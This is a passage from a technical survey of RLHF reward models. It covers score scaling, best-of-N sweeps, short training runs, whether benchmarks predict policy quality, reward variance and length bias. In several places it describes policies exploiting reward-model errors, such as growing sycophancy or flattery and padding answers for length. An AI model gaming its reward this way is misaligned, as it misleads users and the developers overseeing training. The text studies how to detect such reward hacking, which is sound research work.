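On a Reddit summarisation task, a policy with 1 billion parameters won 73.6% of comparisons with reference summaries after two such retrainings, against 62.9% with ordinary PPO. Both figures are averages over three seeds, and a gold reward model judged the comparisons. Three other models gained 9 to 28 points on the same task, and two models gained about 3 points on a chatbot task.

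The reweighting probably accounts for only part of this. The exact weights vary too much to use, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that the current policy is a million times more likely to write than the starting policy was then counts only 1.4% more. In a single-seed comparison, ordinary PPO had a win rate of 59.6%, PPO with only the change to the KL penalty had 67.5%, and the full method with two retrainings had 71.7%. The method also requires knowing how likely the starting policy was to write every labelled response, which rules out most public preference data, and reweighting cannot supply judgements on kinds of response that labellers never saw.

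### Reward models with the same rankings

Ranking tests also don't measure the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by a positive constant c leaves the rankings unchanged but changes the weight exp(r/β) to exp(c·r/β). As *Reward Bias Substitution* points out, this has the same effect as dividing β by c, so two reward models that rank every pair the same way can produce different policies.

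In the earlier example, where response B scored 2 points higher than A, training with β = 1 raised B's share from 10% to 45%. A reward model that tripled these scores would pass and fail the same A/B probes, but a policy trained on it with the same β would write B 98% of the time.

Uneven spacing between scores also matters. In the example with the rare high scores, lowering the top score from 5 to 0.6 leaves every ranking the same, but the flaw then exceeds its starting share only when 1/β reaches about 30, instead of 0.27.

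The effect of multiplying rewards by a constant depends on the algorithm. GRPO removes the constant when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Gao and colleagues expected little effect in their PPO runs without a KL penalty, because their optimiser, Adam, adjusts for the scale of the loss. With PPO and a fixed KL penalty, the constant changes the result. When comparing two reward models, a developer should therefore choose the penalty coefficient β separately for each, so that both policies reach the same KL distance from the reference policy.

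### A best-of-N sweep

Best-of-N is the easiest way to apply real optimisation pressure, since it requires only sampling and scoring. Shapira and colleagues' best-of-N formula weights each response by U^(N−1), where U is the share of responses that score no higher. At N = 16, the weight is 0.00003 for a median response, 0.21 at the 90th percentile and 0.86 at the 99th. The result therefore depends mostly on how many flawed and clean responses rank near the top.

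A single pool of samples is enough for every value of N. Draw S responses to each prompt, say 64, and sort them from lowest to highest score. The response in position i is the best of N responses drawn at random from the pool with probability

C(i−1, N−1) / C(S, N)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up these probabilities for the flawed responses gives the flaw's rate under best-of-N. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used this method for their reward curves, because it is much less noisy than drawing a new sample for each N. With 1,100 prompts, a pool of 64 requires about 70,000 responses.

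The KL distance of best-of-N from the reference policy is at most log N − (N−1)/N, or about 1.8 nats at N = 16. Gao and colleagues treat this bound as the exact value, which is a good approximation when each response is rare and few scores tie. In other cases it can be far too high. For example, if the reference policy always writes the same answer, the distance is zero for every N.

For the example with the rare high scores, the sweep would give these results.

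| N | KL distance, at most | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20.0% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 5.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4.1% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 7.7% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 14.9% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 27.5% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47.4% |

A developer who compared only N = 1 with N = 16 would conclude that the reward model reduces the flaw, and would miss the warning given by the rise in the flaw rate from N = 4 onwards. When the rate turns upwards, the developer should extend the sweep to larger N and read the flawed responses that the reward model selects at the largest N.

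Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N to check whether reward gaps predict behaviour. They split prompts by the sign of the gap, which they had measured on another model's responses. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap. A published PPO version of the same starting policy was also more sycophantic overall, but one checkpoint is weak evidence that best-of-N and PPO agree.

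Best-of-N can only select among answers the reference policy already writes. Suppose the reward model favours answers in which all ten sentences flatter the user, and the reference policy flatters in each sentence with an independent probability of 10%. Such an answer appears once in 10 billion samples, so no practical sweep would find it. But training can first reinforce answers with two or three flattering sentences, which raises the rate per sentence. Once that rate reaches 50%, a fully flattering answer appears about once in 1,000 samples, often enough for training to reinforce it directly.

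Best-of-N selection also doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't show a habit spreading from one kind of prompt to another. It uses only the order of the scores, so it picks the same response whether the top score is 5 or 0.6.

### A short training run

Training a policy for a limited number of steps tests what best-of-N leaves out. The run should use the algorithm, prompts and reward processing planned for the full run. For scale, *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 600 steps of GRPO, with β = 0.02 and four seeds per setting. It recommends testing on at least two reference policies, since a result may depend on one policy's particular outputs.

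A short run moves the policy less far from its starting point than the number of steps suggests. Gao and colleagues found that under PPO without a KL penalty, the KL distance from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run one tenth as long would cover only about a hundredth of the distance. A developer should plot how often the flaw appears against KL distance as well as steps, and compare the distance reached with the distance planned for the full run.

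Lowering β, the KL penalty coefficient, lets the policy move further from its starting point in a short run. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping, because the gold score depended on the distance the policy had moved and not on the strength of the penalty. If the flaw's effect on the policy also depends on distance in this way, a short run with a weak penalty can substitute for a longer run with a strong one. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

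Stopping a training run too early can hide a later reversal. In the example with rare high scores, 92% of GRPO groups of eight contain no answer that scores 5. In those groups, clean answers get a positive advantage whenever the group also includes a flawed one, so the flaw becomes less common at first. In the other 8%, every clean answer scores below the group's mean and gets a negative advantage. The high-scoring flawed answers become more common, appear in more groups and eventually dominate.

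At each checkpoint, the developer should record:

- the flaw's rate on a fixed set of prompts that training doesn't use
- the KL distance from the reference policy
- the reward model's average score
- a measure of quality independent of the reward model, such as correct answers or human ratings
- the length of responses and other features that may change along with the flaw
- the reward gap on the current policy's responses, and the share of groups with both flawed and clean answers

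If the reward model's score keeps rising while independently measured quality stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model's errors. If the flaw becomes less frequent while the reward gap shrinks towards zero, the decline may soon reverse, so the run should continue.

### How many prompts

A small test set can easily miss a real change. To compare a flaw's rate before training, p₁, with its rate afterwards, p₂, the number of prompts needed for each policy is about

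n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. The factor 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution.

| Change in the flaw's rate | Prompts per policy |
|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 290 |
| 20% to 25% | 1,100 |
| 20% to 22% | 6,500 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |

The formula assumes one response per prompt and different prompts for each policy. Using the same prompts for both usually reduces the number needed, because some prompts produce the flaw under either policy. Extra responses to the same prompt help less than new prompts. It is also best to choose the checkpoint to be used for the comparison in advance, since a developer who tests ten and reports the worst will often find a rise by chance.

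More prompts don't reduce the variation between training runs. Ackermann and colleagues repeated one PPO experiment with three seeds, each with its own starting policy and preference data, and the win rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. Training one policy per reward model therefore can't reliably show a five-point difference between two reward models.

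## Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score

A reward-model benchmark measures ranking accuracy on a large set of prompts, each with a good response and one or more worse ones. Many developers pick a reward model from the top of a benchmark's list instead of training their own.

Several groups have tested this practice by training policies on many reward models and comparing the policies' performance with the reward models' benchmark scores. They measured overall quality, such as exam accuracy or people's votes, rather than the rate of any particular flaw. Even so, their results are the most direct evidence of how well a reward model's accuracy on fixed responses predicts the outcome of training.

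### Early mismatches

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared reward models on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, as well as in best-of-16 sampling and PPO training. Several reward models clearly beat a 13-billion-parameter baseline both on RewardBench and in best-of-16. Only one of them, a 70-billion-parameter model, produced a better policy overall after PPO than the baseline did.

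*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. It attributes this to more stable training under moderately accurate reward models. The policies were scored by other reward models, not people, so the result depends on how well those scores reflect policy quality.

### Accuracy when the true reward is known

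In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured the strength of the link using reward models in place of human preferences. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model served in turn as the "gold" standard, with the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairs.

For each pair, they measured the copy's accuracy on RewardBench and optimised a policy against the copy. With J for a policy's average gold reward, they scored the result as

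(J(trained on the copy) − J(start)) / (J(trained on the gold model) − J(start))

A value of 1 means the copy worked as well as the gold model. The rank correlation between accuracy and this value was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Copies with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. The published figures imply that, under PPO, the most accurate copy produced the best policy for fewer than half of the ten gold models.

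These conditions favoured the benchmark because all ten reward models came from the same language model and differed only in label noise, and the test and the training used the same prompts. As the researchers replaced more of the test prompts with rewritten ones, the correlation for PPO fell steadily.

Sampling test responses only from the policy's starting model brought unexpectedly little benefit here. The correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N. In Hahm and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, on-policy sampling reversed the conclusion about the keyword. One likely reason for the difference is that random label flips cause errors on all kinds of responses, while the keyword was tied to better answers in one policy.

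The quality of the test responses had a larger effect. For PPO, accuracy best predicted policy performance when the better response in each pair came from near the top of the gold ranking and the worse one from the middle. For best-of-N, it predicted best when the pairs compared a middling response with a poor one. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's stronger optimisation, which moves the policy to responses where only the ordering near the top matters.

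A reward model's accuracy on one subject also poorly predicted PPO's effect on that subject. In mathematics, the correlation was 0.61 for best-of-N but only 0.15 for PPO, perhaps because training on one type of prompt changes the policy's answers to other types.

If a copy's score were the gold score plus normally distributed noise, the simple case described earlier, accuracy would be enough. The copy's accuracy a would fix how much of any gain in its score is a gain in gold reward:

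share = sin²(180° · (a − 0.5))

The share is 50% at an accuracy of 75%, and 21% at an accuracy of 65%. Real copies did not follow this pattern. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell as N grew. With another, it fell for nearly every copy, even at similar accuracy.

### Predicting people's votes

Frick and colleagues tested nine popular reward models on real users. They sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired each reward model's top-scoring response, as the chosen one, with a response of random rank, as the rejected one. They used DPO to train a separate policy on each reward model's pairs, then entered the nine policies in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers.

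After 12,190 votes, the nine policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, and the model they were trained from was rated 1178. The 44-point gap between the highest and lowest policies corresponds to the higher one winning about 56% of votes. Four policies rated slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error. The policy trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, had the lowest rating.

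Accuracy on individual pairs labelled by people predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers scored each reward model by its weaker prompt categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one category. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings, but the researchers had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, which left little variation for its scores to explain.

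Another metric compared how a reward model and people ranked 20 chat models. It had almost no correlation with the trained policies' ratings. On hard prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the chat models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but agreed with people on only 57% of individual pairs. The policy trained with it was rated no higher than the starting model. Errors on individual pairs can cancel out in a ranking of models, but the policy learns from those pairs. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest using accuracy to judge reward models meant for training, and ranking correlation to judge those meant for comparing models.

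With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also compared more than 70 combinations of metric and category, so the best one probably looks good partly by luck. Because DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, the experiment doesn't show how the reward models would score the new responses a policy generates during PPO.

### RewardBench 2 in best-of-N and PPO

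*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' benchmark scores with how well the models worked for both selecting responses and training policies. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. In most areas, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

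For best-of-N, the researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, and let each of 113 reward models select one. The average quality of the selected responses on seven standard tests had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score. The researchers chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly in most of their 16 attempts that the choice of reward model made less difference.

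They then trained the same starting policy with PPO on each of 17 reward models and averaged each trained policy's scores over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data scored 60.3. The best-of-16 and PPO columns below use different sets of tests, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
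|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Deliberately bad, from flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Among the nine reward models in the top row, benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points and PPO results by 1.2. The best policy scored 60.7 and came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score, 55.5. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score, 49.8, produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the one with the highest produced a policy that scored 59.8. The benchmark therefore could not identify the best reward model in this range. The differences in PPO results are small enough that they may be chance, so they don't show that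 a lower benchmark score is better.

Across all 17 reward models, the published figures give a correlation of 0.72 between benchmark scores and PPO results. Without the three deliberately bad models, the correlation is −0.72. A high correlation may therefore show only that a benchmark separates terrible reward models from the rest. To judge whether a benchmark can help them choose, developers need the correlation among the reward models they are still considering.

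The PPO results also leave out some failures. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint across a range of training settings. A policy that peaked early and then declined would therefore look as good as one that reached the same peak and stayed there.

### When the reward model and the policy have different lineages

The highest-scoring reward model in the table raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. Like the other two reward models in its row, it started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The policy started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which shares a base model with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but was trained differently afterwards, so a lineage mismatch can arise even between models with the same base. A mismatch between the prompts used for the reward model and for PPO also hurt, but less.

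Best-of-16 results did not predict the problem, since the three Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at selecting among the Tulu policy's own responses. They could rank the starting policy's responses, so the problem probably arose as training changed the policy.

The researchers don't establish the cause. In a separate test with 977 prompts, reward models slightly favoured text from the language model they started from, or from related models. That might pull a policy away from the kind of text it writes well. Differences in score scale could also contribute, since PPO with a fixed KL penalty is sensitive to scale. The gap remained when the researchers reran the Llama-based reward models with β lowered from 0.05 to 0.0325, but a larger difference in scale would need a larger change in β.

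Other benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. Across these reward models, scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two parts of Frick and colleagues' benchmark correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on RewardBench 2, and Llama-based models ranked first or tied for first on all of them. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished one.

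The evidence for this effect comes from three reward models and one policy, and the effect may not hold for every training method. In Frick and colleagues' DPO experiment, a reward model from the unrelated InternLM family raised the Llama policy's rating by 26 points, while one built on Llama 3.1 8B left it unchanged. Those reward models did not score the changed policy's responses during DPO, which may be why lineage mattered less.

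### Reward variance

A reward model can also rank responses correctly and still give training very little to work with. Reward variance measures how far apart its scores are on one policy's responses to one prompt:

Var(r) = ½ · E[(r(y) − r(y′))²]

Here y and y′ are two independent samples from the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow if this variance is low, however accurate the reward model is.

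For example, suppose a policy writes a bad answer (true reward 0), a fair answer (0.5) and a good answer (1) about a third of the time each. It almost never writes a fourth, terrible answer.

| Answer | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Terrible | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.98 | 0.4 |
| Fair | 0.99 | 0.3 |
| Good | 1 | 1 |

Both reward models use the full range from 0 to 1. A ranks all six pairs correctly, while B ranks the bad answer above the fair one, so it scores 83%. But the variance of the rewards for the policy's answers is 0.00007 for A and 0.096 for B.

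In the simplest form of policy gradient, the method behind PPO and GRPO, each answer has its own adjustable weight. The logarithm of that weight changes in each step by

step size · π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

With a step size of 1, the good answer's log-weight rises by ⅓ · (1 − 0.99) = 0.0033 under A and by ⅓ · (1 − 0.567) = 0.144 under B. After one step, the policy's average true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.501 with A and to 0.535 with B, so B, the less accurate reward model, produces about 31 times as much improvement.

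The general theorem covers ordinary language models. It states that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time grows by a factor of 10. The proof starts from an earlier result that a low variance makes the gradient small. A small gradient might still grow quickly once training starts, so Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives shrink with the variance, which keeps the policy from quickly reaching a region where the gradient is large.

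Variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. Suppose Y and Z are both good answers, but one reward model gives a high score only to Y and another only to Z. A policy that sometimes writes Y but almost never Z will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes Z but almost never Y. No single ranking of reward models can therefore be right for every policy.

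### Accuracy and variance in experiments

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, using a published reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of preference pairs, some sampled from the policy and the rest from a public dataset. They put all scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

| Training pairs from the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the public responses |
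|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A benchmark made from the public responses would rank these reward models in almost the reverse order of their accuracy on the policy's own responses. The reward models that did well on the public responses but poorly on the policy's tended to produce worse policies and more reward hacking.

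The researchers also trained with the true reward, whose variance was 0.256, and with a compressed version that kept its ranking but had a variance of 0.111. The compressed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, even the uncompressed true reward did worse than one of the learned reward models.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. Its correlation with the average of the two was highest, at 0.94. These figures come from only seven reward functions, and the correlation with accuracy is negative largely because two of them combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy isn't always negatively related to the gain.

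High variance isn't enough on its own either. In a second experiment with four published reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but the true reward didn't rise to match because the model was inaccurate. Low variance slows training, whereas low accuracy can send it in the wrong direction, and a longer run makes that worse.

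### Tied scores from language-model judges

GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so scores that are close together don't slow it in the same way, but exactly equal scores do. Judges often give equal scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, studied judges that check a response against a list of criteria. The judge either marked each criterion as true or false, or rated the response from 0 to 10.

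In one of their examples, six of eight responses earn a reward of 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0. Of the 28 possible pairs, 15 are ties. GRPO gives each of the six responses at 0.8 an advantage of about +0.47, so training reinforces all six equally, even if only one of them flatters the user.

The researchers trained two small policies with GRPO, using two judges, and had a larger model grade the policies' answers to medical and scientific questions. Ratings reduced ties in all eight settings and produced better policies than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, a total that could easily be due to chance. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons, even though they made its verdicts less accurate in all four settings the researchers checked. Testing this judge for accuracy alone would therefore have favoured true-or-false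 verdicts, which usually trained worse policies.

Lower accuracy sometimes coincided with worse training results. When a judge assessed all criteria in one call instead of separately, its accuracy fell in seven of eight settings, more groups had identical rewards, and the policies did better in only 6 of 16 comparisons. The judges were also reliably useful for selecting responses. Best-of-N's average gain over a single response grew from 7.8 points at N = 4 to 17.2 at N = 40.

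### Retraining a reward model on the policy's responses

If a reward model separates a policy's responses poorly, one remedy is to train it on those responses. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this without new labels. It gives the reward model a second output, which predicts the model's average score for the current policy's responses to a prompt. Responses that score clearly above this prediction count as good and those clearly below it as bad, and the reward model learns to separate the two groups further. The policy trains on the updated scores and supplies new responses for the next round.

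With Qwen3-4B as the policy, the reward model's average score over six benchmarks rose from 76.0 to 77.3. It reached only 76.5 when the researchers kept the policy fixed, and 76.4 when they trained the reward model further on old preference pairs. They then trained a fresh policy on the improved reward model and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini judging the responses. The policy's win rate was 31.9% before any reinforcement learning. Training on the original reward model lowered it to 30.2%, while training on the improved one, which scored 1.3 points higher on the benchmarks, raised it to 33.9%.

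However, the method doesn't reliably remove flaws, because the reward model's own scores determine which responses count as good. If flattering responses already score above average, they count as good, and the update strengthens the preference for flattery. Correcting such an error requires outside information, such as human labels.

### Where benchmark scores help

A benchmark can quickly filter out poor reward models. RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to run on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters, and it would have excluded the one that lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. Benchmark scores are also well suited to choosing a reward model for best-of-N, because Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal in that setting.

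A benchmark can also predict training results better when it matches the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with GRPO on 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on CARE, which matched the task, explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its scores, which reflect individual users' preferences, predict best-of-N and PPO results better than other benchmarks do.

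Reward models that pass the filter with similar scores can still lead to opposite outcomes. *R-Align* (2026) used two judges with comparable benchmark results, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train the same Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a reward model with a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily produce a better policy, and that its vulnerability to exploitation mattered more.

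Better metrics have narrowed this gap but not closed it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes weighting each wrong ranking by the harm it would do in training, since some errors are harmless or even useful. The weighted metric usually predicted policy quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no test on fixed responses can certify the result of removing a bias from a reward model.

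A developer with several acceptable candidates should therefore compare them on responses from the policy they will train. The responses sampled for an on-policy probe are enough to measure each candidate's variance and share of ties, and the developer can measure accuracy by labelling some of them. The final choice still needs a short training run with each remaining candidate, because the Llama-based reward models passed best-of-16 but failed in PPO.

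## Length: probe results beside trained behaviour

Length is the easiest feature to compare between a reward model and the policy trained on it, because counting words doesn't require a judge. Reward models from 2023 strongly favoured longer answers, and the policies trained on them wrote much longer answers. The evidence is less clear for newer reward models, since three common tests of the same reward model can give conflicting results.

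### Strong preferences in early reward models

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to open questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by votes, and RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse reply. The average answer length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

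To see how much of the rise in reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so about 2% of the gain was not due to length. This share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers started close to the length limit and had little room to grow. The WebGPT figure is rough because few answers from the two policies had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was still only 15%.

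They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

This reward is highest when an answer has the target length L, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. Policies trained on it beat the starting policy in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the learned reward models did so in 58%, 58% and 63%, respectively.

The language models that judged these comparisons may favour long answers, but that can't explain the whole result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave longer answers on WebGPT than training on the formula did (141 tokens against 118), but those answers won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the policy had to reach the target length by adding description. Without the penalty, the formula's win rate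 fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO: tripling the KL weight, rescaling rewards, penalizing length, and leaving long answers out of the updates. In every run where the reward improved, the answers were still longer than the starting policy's. On WebGPT, the successful changes kept answers to between 120 and 128 tokens. The length penalty and the removal of long answers each prevented the reward from improving on two of the three datasets.

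They also changed the reward models' training data. Balancing removes preference pairs until, at each length difference, the longer answer is preferred as often as the shorter one. Another method adds pairs in which the worse answer answers a different prompt. The table shows the average correlation between score and length among eight answers to the same prompt, next to the length of the trained policy's answers.

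| Dataset | Reward model's data | Within-prompt correlation | Tokens before PPO | Tokens after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Original | 0.72 | 100 | 230 |
| WebGPT | Mismatched pairs added | 0.35 | 100 | 139 |
| Stack | Original | 0.55 | 203 | 257 |
| Stack | Mismatched pairs added | 0.37 | 203 | 256 |
| Stack | Balanced | −0.09 | 203 | 148 |
| RLCD | Original | 0.67 | 59 | 94 |
| RLCD | Mismatched pairs added | 0.43 | 59 | 112 |
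| RLCD | Balanced | 0.62 | 59 | 82 |

The sign of the correlation predicted the direction of change in length in every row, and also for a reward model trained to prefer harmless answers, which had a correlation of about −0.3 and didn't make answers longer. The size of the correlation predicted the size of the change much less well. Adding mismatched pairs on RLCD cut the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, yet the policy's answers became longer than with the original data. On Stack, the correlation was only −0.09, but the trained policy's answers were a quarter shorter than the starting policy's.

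On WebGPT, balancing brought the correlation down to −0.13 but also lowered the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, and Singhal and colleagues report no policy trained on that model. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation.

The strength of the length bias would have been hard to predict from the preference data alone. The longer answer won 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD, yet WebGPT produced the reward model whose scores correlated most strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had low confidence on most pairs, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length.

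### Padding and information

Developers have since curated preference data to remove the bias towards length. The next table shows three tests of five reward models. The padding columns come from Fein and colleagues' mathematics test described earlier. They show how often the reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one, before and after a language model padded the correct solution. The pooled column is the rank correlation between score and length over all responses in RewardBench 2. The last column is the average within-prompt correlation among 64 answers that a small Llama model wrote to each AlpacaEval prompt.

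| Reward model | Accuracy, concise | Accuracy, padded | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |

All three tests give consistent results for DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models. For the three newer Skywork models, padding lowers the score, but longer answers to the same prompt still tend to score slightly higher. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation between length and score is clearly positive when pooled across prompts but slightly negative within prompts.

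A reward model can penalise padding and still make a policy's answers longer. Suppose it gives 1 point for each useful fact and subtracts 0.5 points per 100 words. Adding 100 words of filler to a fixed answer lowers its score by 0.5. But if the policy's longer answers contain one more useful fact per 100 words, each extra 100 words raises the score by 0.5, so training makes answers longer. The growth should stop once another 100 words would add less than half a fact. If a reward model instead rewards length itself, only the KL penalty or a length limit limits the growth.

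The GRPO runs in *Reward Bias Substitution* used one of these reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B. After training without a length penalty, the average answer had 204 tokens (95% interval 194 to 212), up from 192 before training. The increase is small and may be partly chance, and a 256-token limit during training left little room for growth. Still, there was no sign of the shortening that the padding test would suggest. Adding a length penalty shortened the answers but also made the policy overconfident.

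Rewards for information can lengthen answers even without a learned reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who used GRPO with written lists of criteria. Criteria that required something to be present made up 90.2% of the weight. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of these criteria tended to be longer. Criteria that required something to be absent showed no such link. The policy's answers got longer during training, probably because covering more points takes more words.

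The extra words may still not be useful. A reward model can reward invented detail as if it were real information, as Wang and colleagues found with Skywork-Llama-8B. A developer who sees answers getting longer should therefore check whether the added claims are true.

### Corrections that pool prompts

Several methods try to remove the preference for length from the reward. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two outputs whose sum has to predict the preference labels. An extra term in the training loss pushes one output to correlate with length and the other not to:

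|correlation(quality output, length)| − correlation(length output, length)

Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality output. Policies trained this way had higher win scores than policies trained on an ordinary reward model when their answers were equally long. This evidence comes from trained policies, so it is more relevant than a test of the reward model alone, although the main comparisons used language models as judges.

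*ODIN* also tested simpler remedies. A larger KL weight limited the growth in length but lowered the win score, because the policy stayed close to its starting point. A fixed penalty per token helped less than the two-output model. The right penalty depends on how reward and length vary together in the policy's answers, and that relationship changes during training.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, corrected a reward model's scores without changing the model. They fitted a smooth curve of score against length over a large pool of responses, then subtracted from each response's score the curve's value at that length. This took 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 responses. Across 33 reward models, the correction raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points. Policies trained with DPO on pairs chosen by the corrected scores also had better length-controlled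 win rates, which adjust for judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

The method assumes that length carries no information about true quality. If longer answers are better on average, the curve includes part of that difference, and subtracting the curve removes reward the policy should receive. The curve also combines responses to different prompts, and answers to prompts that call for long responses may get high scores for reasons unrelated to length.

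The following invented scores show what can go wrong. Prompt A asks for a date and prompt B for an essay. The best-fitting straight line through all six scores rises 2 points per 100 words, so each corrected score is the original minus 2 points per 100 words.

| Prompt | Words | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| A | 200 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| A | 300 | 2.0 | −4.0 |
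| B | 500 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 600 | 10.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 700 | 11.0 | −3.0 |

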